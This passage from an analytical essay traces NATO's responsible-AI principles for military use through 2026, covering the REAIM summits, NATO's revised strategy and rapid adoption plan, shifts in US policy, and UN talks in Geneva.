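The Dutch ministers replied that REAIM was about military AI as a whole and was never meant to replace the UN talks on autonomous weapons. They supported a ban on weapons that cannot comply with international law, but saw little backing for negotiations outside the UN framework, which all the major military powers had joined. They argued that a treaty without those powers might achieve little. The United States, by contrast, opposed a binding agreement and preferred to apply existing law. Steene and Jenks call the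 US declaration "only a first step" and stress that it leaves states' legal obligations unchanged, including those under the law of armed conflict.

The reply makes a good point about scope. A treaty limited to weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would not cover Maven or the vehicle software, where people make the final decision. The declaration covers both kinds of system for the states that endorse it. It also leaves room for a treaty, because endorsers agree to promote the measures "without prejudice" to discussions elsewhere. Austria, a leading advocate of binding rules, did not join the Call to Action but endorsed the declaration in November.

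The reply is less convincing on enforcement. Existing law binds states, but it does not require many of the measures the declaration adds, such as training against automation bias. Nobody checks whether endorsers carry out these measures. The NATO Principles are no more enforceable, although NATO has a permanent board to work on them. The declaration's endorsers held their first plenary in March 2024 and planned three working groups, with the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain sharing the chairs.

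## 2024 to 2026: a revised strategy and a split among allies

Four months after that plenary, on 10 July 2024, NATO released a revised AI strategy, which allied leaders endorsed at their summit in Washington. The revision left the six NATO Principles unchanged. NATO again published only a summary of the strategy.

Many of the changes respond to generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images or audio on request. ChatGPT did not exist when ministers agreed the first strategy. In the new summary, NATO calls it "vital" to use such technologies as soon as possible where they apply. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the summary was optimistic and did not explain how NATO should use the technologies.

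The unchanged principles do not fit this technology well. Reliability requires an explicit, well-defined use case, but the summary describes the newest models as multi-purpose. Testers can measure how often the vehicle-detection software misses a truck, but a chatbot that summarises reports one day and drafts orders the next has no single error rate. NATO seems to be responding by defining uses one at a time, since the first outcome on its list is a growing range of use cases for the NATO Enterprise that adhere to the principles. This can work if staff keep to the defined uses, but much of the appeal of a general-purpose model is that they can use it for other tasks.

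The revision makes a firmer commitment to testing. It calls for an alliance-wide system of testing, evaluation, verification and validation, built on test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. Breaking Defense noted that the 2021 text said such centres "could" support NATO's plans, while the new one says NATO "will" use them. By March 2024 the network had 182 centres in 28 allied countries. Testers there should be able to determine whether an application is safe and complies with the principles. Progress since then is hard to judge. NATO records that its range for uncrewed systems in Latvia began a first testing campaign in March 2026, but not whether testers check systems against the six principles. The revision also asks for assessment templates, a task that fits the Review Board.

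Another addition concerns AI-enabled disinformation. NATO (2024) announced that the revised strategy identified this as a concern "for the first time", although Breaking Defense found a shorter, less urgent passage on it in the 2021 summary. The principles offer little help against disinformation by adversaries because they govern only the allies' own use of AI.

Finally, NATO promised to contribute more to international norms for the responsible use of AI in defence. Allies would have to agree on those norms to keep the promise, but within 19 months they were publicly divided over a REAIM text.

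### A deadline of 24 months

A NATO annual report from the month of the revision also led to a plan to adopt technology faster, the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which leaders endorsed in The Hague in June 2025. Under the plan, allies aim to bring new technological products into their armed forces within 24 months. It covers all new technology, not only AI, and offers shared objectives and best practices to help allies improve their procedures, commit resources and "accept risk".

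NATO's public description does not specify which kind of risk it means. A ministry can buy from a young company that may fail without violating the NATO Principles, but the reliability principle rules out sending a poorly tested targeting program to a combat unit. The plan includes testing and NATO "standards of approval" meant to build trust in new products, so it does not simply trade safety for speed.

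The deadline still limits the time available to apply the principles. Two years is long enough to collect the winter's worth of images that developers need to make the vehicle software work on snow. But if a test in month 22 shows too many errors, the team could delay the release, restrict the software to the conditions in which it works, or release it anyway. Delay or restriction would be more consistent with the principles, though an official under pressure to meet the deadline may favour release. Neither the plan's public description nor the strategy summary contains a rule for that choice.

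The two documents do not contradict each other on paper, but NATO's attention has moved towards speed. Its timeline of milestones lists no new measure specifically on responsible AI since July 2024, while in July 2026 allies announced more than $40 billion for counter-drone capabilities over five years. NATO's current web page also puts faster adoption first among its four aims for AI, ahead of responsible use, which came first in the 2021 and 2024 summaries. The new order may only be an editor's choice.

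### From Seoul to A Coruña

The second REAIM summit met in Seoul in September 2024. More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed its non-binding Blueprint for Action, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean research institute.

The Blueprint came closer to NATO's list than the Call to Action had. In one paragraph, REAIM (2024) covered compliance with law, human responsibility that "can never be transferred to machines", safeguards against malfunction and bias, appropriate human involvement, and personnel who can understand and trace what a system produces. The Blueprint also acknowledged the US Political Declaration and stressed human control over decisions on nuclear weapons.

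A month later the United States and 13 other NATO allies were among the 22 sponsors of a draft UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024). At that point NATO, REAIM, the UN and the United States were all promoting broadly the same ideas.

The third summit, delayed from the second half of 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Donald Trump had returned to the White House since the previous summit. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that only 35 of the 85 attending states endorsed the outcome text, Pathways to Action, at the summit. RSIS counted 40 by late February. Pathways to Action was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

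Pathways to Action is meant to put the ideas of the earlier summits into practice. The table compares it with the NATO Principles, and the numbers refer to paragraphs in Pathways to Action.

| NATO principle | Pathways to Action (February 2026) |
|---|---|
| Lawfulness | 8, 16: compliance with international law, naming humanitarian and human rights law; legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
| Responsibility and accountability | 10, 12, 20: states and individuals remain accountable; decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it; clear chains of command |
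| Explainability and traceability | 13, 18: training so that users understand a system's limits; audit trails, documentation and incident reporting |
| Reliability | 15: testing, certification "where appropriate", and defined use cases for which a system has passed its tests |
| Governability | 12, 14, 27: appropriate human involvement; attention to unanticipated behaviour and interface design; no deactivation clause |
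| Bias mitigation | 11: unintended bias recognised as a challenge; no general duty to reduce it |

The overlap is largest on reliability, where REAIM linked testing to defined use cases and included certification, as NATO had done in 2021. It is smallest on bias and on switching a system off. Pathways to Action also goes further than NATO's list in places. It encourages each state to designate a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and suggests visits to facilities and crisis-communication arrangements. It also warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could outpace the methods for checking AI.

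Most of this comes with qualifiers such as "consider", "encourage" or "where feasible", and all of it is voluntary. An ally that already applied the NATO Principles would have had few new duties. Even so, Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some states were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

Unlike the document agreed in Seoul, Pathways to Action does not mention human control over nuclear decisions. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on their arsenals. This can be only part of the explanation, since the United States had accepted such a clause in Seoul. The text also omits the Political Declaration, although it refers to the UN's work and the earlier REAIM documents.

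### Which allies stayed out

*A Coruña Declaration* (2026), the official list of endorsements from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45 states by July 2026, including 24 NATO allies. The eight allies not on the list are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Slovakia and the United States.

The eight allies that did not endorse Pathways to Action had all endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. Albania, Hungary and Iceland, the only allies that had not endorsed the Call to Action, endorsed Pathways to Action. Support among today's 32 allies therefore fell from 29 to 24.

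The seven European governments do not appear to have explained their absence publicly. Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the relationship's future, made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions concern at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while adversaries do not.

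None of these accounts names any of the seven countries, so it is unclear which reason, if any, applies to each. Closeness to Russia does not fully explain the split either. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia, but so do Finland and Norway, which endorsed the text.

### What Washington now means by responsible AI

At the UN General Assembly's 2025 session, the United States voted against a new resolution on military AI, after supporting a similar one a year earlier. Its *Explanation of vote* rejected "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" as a threat to sovereignty and innovation. The statement also called the United States the "gold standard" for military AI and cited as evidence that its military had been the first to adopt ethical principles for the technology, a reference to the Pentagon's 2020 principles.

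They also welcomed discussion outside the UN with other countries. REAIM is outside the UN, so the statement does not explain why the United States declined to endorse Pathways to Action a few months later.

The Pentagon's tone changed in January 2026. A strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month that the days of "equitable AI" were gone and that responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. He added that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

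Hegseth's definition covers lawfulness and part of reliability. It does not mention explainability, governability or human accountability, though other American rules may still require them. It conflicts most clearly with the Pentagon's own principle on bias, which is called "equitable". The practical difference may be smaller than the rhetoric suggests. NATO's version of that principle does not use the word, and a program that mistakes farm trucks for military vehicles because of poor training data is not "objectively truthful" either. The definition also does not require the work that exposes such errors, such as recording where the data came from, and losing that work would matter more than the conflict over wording.

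In June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's memorandum NSM-25. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet, describes the older document as outdated and burdened with "ideological mandates". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from an American privacy group, criticizes the change because NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, while the new memorandum, in EPIC's view, gives agencies little guidance on protecting rights. EPIC's criticism concerns civil liberties more than conduct on the battlefield.

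Two of the memorandum's orders matter more to allies. One instructs the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and the new text will determine whether senior officials must still review most autonomous weapons. The other requires agencies to ensure that no company or other outside body can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. This order does not stop commanders from switching off a system themselves, so it is compatible with the governability principle.

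The United States does not appear to have formally repealed the 2020 principles or withdrawn from the Political Declaration. But the diplomats who cited the Pentagon's principles in 2025 did not mention the declaration, which seems to be politically neglected.

American forces were meanwhile using AI in combat. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that Maven, the system NATO also bought, helped them identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe an allegation that a US strike on a school relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm they do not name reportedly picked the target, and human checks missed the error. If that is right, the system failed both Hegseth's test of truthfulness and NATO's test of reliability. NATO's principles differ in also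 requiring testing and review, which give people a chance to notice old data before an attack.

### The UN exchanges in Geneva

The resolution that the United States opposed, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, passed by 167 votes to 5. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* lists the other opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, so no other NATO ally voted against it.

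The vote led to informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN meeting of this kind on military AI as a whole. According to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the opening session was supposed to give participants a shared baseline. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information sharing and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants reached no consensus beyond broad agreement that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states prepare possible next steps for the General Assembly that autumn.

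Klare's account notes the American absence but does not give any other ally's position. The votes of 2025 are more informative, and they show that the split was not simply between Washington and everyone else. The United Nations recorded Britain and France voting with the United States and Russia against a separate resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. All three nuclear-armed allies thus opposed the text, although they had earlier said publicly that they would never leave a nuclear decision to AI.

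In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the Geneva exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but they expect the patchwork of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult. The same reluctance hampered the UN's separate talks on autonomous weapons in November. Those talks produced a watered-down agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

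### Eroded or intact?

ICDS takes the bleaker view, arguing that allied unity on responsible AI depended on American leadership and that competition with China drove Washington's turn towards speed. The diplomatic record supports this. In little more than a year, the United States went from sponsoring a UN resolution on military AI to voting against its successor. It then declined to endorse the REAIM text and missed the Geneva exchanges. NATO promised in 2024 to shape international norms, but it can hardly do so if its most powerful member stays away from the forums where states discuss them.

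ICDS is less persuasive when it describes a cultural gap in which the United States hurries and Europe is more careful. Seven of the eight allies missing from Spain's list are European, and Canada is on it. European governments also endorsed the 24-month plan, and ICDS urges them to deploy military AI faster, though safely. Britain endorsed Pathways to Action and then, in September 2026, announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson report that some British policymakers worry about becoming more dependent on an ally they do not trust, including that the United States could hold a "kill switch".

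The more hopeful reading is that allies disagree about international texts but still hold the same principles inside NATO. NATO's web page still listed all six principles unchanged on 30 November 2026, and no ally appears to have disowned them. A missing endorsement proves little by itself. Albania, Hungary and Iceland did not endorse the Call to Action but remained committed to the NATO Principles, and Latvia, which is not on Spain's list, hosts the NATO range that began testing uncrewed systems in March.

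However, an unchanged list is weak evidence of agreement. Under the consensus rule, one government could block any change, so the text would stay the same even if allies no longer agreed on what it means. The United States has clearly reduced its support for promoting these norms abroad. It is harder to tell whether it also applies the NATO Principles differently from its allies, because governments publish little about how they apply them.

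Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has largely succeeded in making autonomous systems work together but has not settled who has authority over them. Two allies might share a system that proposes a strike faster than a person can properly review it. One might permit the strike and the other forbid it, and both could cite the same commitment to "appropriate" human judgement. Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold for lethal action in machine-readable form before allies put a shared system into service, so that commanders would at least know about such a conflict before an operation began.
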